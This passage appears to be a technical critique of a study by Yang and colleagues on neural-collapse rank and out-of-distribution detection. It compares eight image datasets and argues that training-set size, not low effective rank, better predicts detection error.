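Before fine-tuning, the student was identical to the teacher, whose error on other domains was 1.09%. Fine-tuning on labels raised the student's error to 22.30%, and the teacher's loss reduced it by less than one percentage point. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student with the same architecture and starting weights has little to learn from the teacher, but this student had lost much of the teacher's ability on other domains.

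The form of the loss might be the reason. The network $h$ can magnify very small differences in the student's feature, just as a linear probe can detect subclasses that differ only slightly. The loss can therefore be low even when these differences are too small for an OOD score to use. Nobody has tested this, and it does not explain why the same loss worked better for the ResNet.

The paper also states that the effective rank of a DINOv2 student falls during fine-tuning while its detection error rises, but it gives no figures for the fall in rank. Even with figures, two trends over the same epochs would not show that one caused the other, because fine-tuning changes much else about the features.

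### Collapse and failure across datasets

If low rank causes the failure on other domains, the networks with the lowest rank for their number of classes should fail most. These are the figures for ordinary training of the ResNet-50, from most to least collapsed:

| Dataset | Effective rank per class | Within-class share (%) | Training images per class | Accuracy (%) | Mahalanobis FPR@95, other domains (%) |
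|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.86 | 0.9 | 7,775 | 99.7 | 12.7 |
| Fashion | 0.88 | 2.8 | 4,500 | 98.4 | 6.3 |
| Food | 0.97 | 2.0 | 750 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Tissue | 1.06 | 7.2 | 21,612 | 78.9 | 3.7 |
| Yoga | 1.13 | 65.1 | 577 | 84.8 | 30.2 |
| EuroSAT | 1.15 | 6.5 | 2,089 | 99.3 | 13.7 |
| Garbage | 13.2 | 77.2 | 385 | 90.0 | 14.5 |
| Rock | 61.6 | 89.5 | 249 | 66.5 | 46.5 |

Yang and colleagues class the first six as severely collapsed and describe Garbage and Rock as natural controls. As controls, these two should have been better at detecting other domains, but their average error was 30.5%, compared with 19.8% for the other six. The colon classifier was the most collapsed and had an error of 12.7%, while Rock was by far the least collapsed and had an error of 46.5%. Over all eight datasets, the rank correlation (which compares orderings instead of values) between effective rank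 per class and error is 0.43, whereas the theory predicts a negative correlation.

Low accuracy is a rival explanation, since Food and Rock had the lowest accuracy and the highest FPR@95. FPR@95 here counts false alarms on familiar test images, so it rises if a network places many of them far from their class. The Food network had collapsed, with tightly clustered training features, but it misclassified 47% of test images, so the clustering cannot have extended well to new images. The exception is Tissue, which had an accuracy of only 78.9% but the lowest FPR@95 in the table.

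The number of training images per class predicts the error better, with a rank correlation of −0.81. All four datasets with fewer than 1,000 images per class had higher errors than the four with more, though Garbage was only just above EuroSAT. A small dataset also makes the Mahalanobis distance harder to compute. With 1,245 rock photographs in five classes, the within-class covariance can have nonzero variance in at most 1,240 directions, so at least 808 of the 2,048 have no estimate. Di Salvo and colleagues also suspect that unreliable covariance estimates made a Mahalanobis detector worse when they moved to a larger model with more feature dimensions. Covariance estimation can't be the whole problem, though, because the nearest-neighbour score doesn't use a covariance and still had an error of 60.4% on Rock.

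Some networks may also have collapsed less because their datasets were small and gave them fewer training steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the high rank of Rock and Garbage to the variety of images within each class, but the three datasets with the highest within-class share are also the three smallest. Every network trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256, which is about 1,500 steps on Rock and 55,000 on Colon. If the learning rate had stayed at its initial 0.1, weight decay with the momentum they used would have roughly halved an unused direction in the linear example after 1,500 steps and reduced it to almost nothing after 55,000.

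These explanations are hard to separate with eight datasets, because the four with fewer images per class are also the ones made up of ordinary colour photographs, like most of the foreign images. The fine-tuned DINOv2 students show the same split. Their Mahalanobis errors on other domains are 29% to 60% for the four photographic datasets and less than 5% for the rest.

Collapse could still harm detection within a given dataset. The teacher experiments address this more directly because they change the training while keeping the dataset fixed. On six of the eight datasets, rank rose and the error on other domains fell. But the teacher also brings in knowledge from a much larger and more varied set of images, so either that knowledge or the higher rank could have reduced the error. Raising the rank without a teacher, for instance with the penalty that Harun and colleagues used to keep an encoder's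 features apart, would help separate the two explanations.
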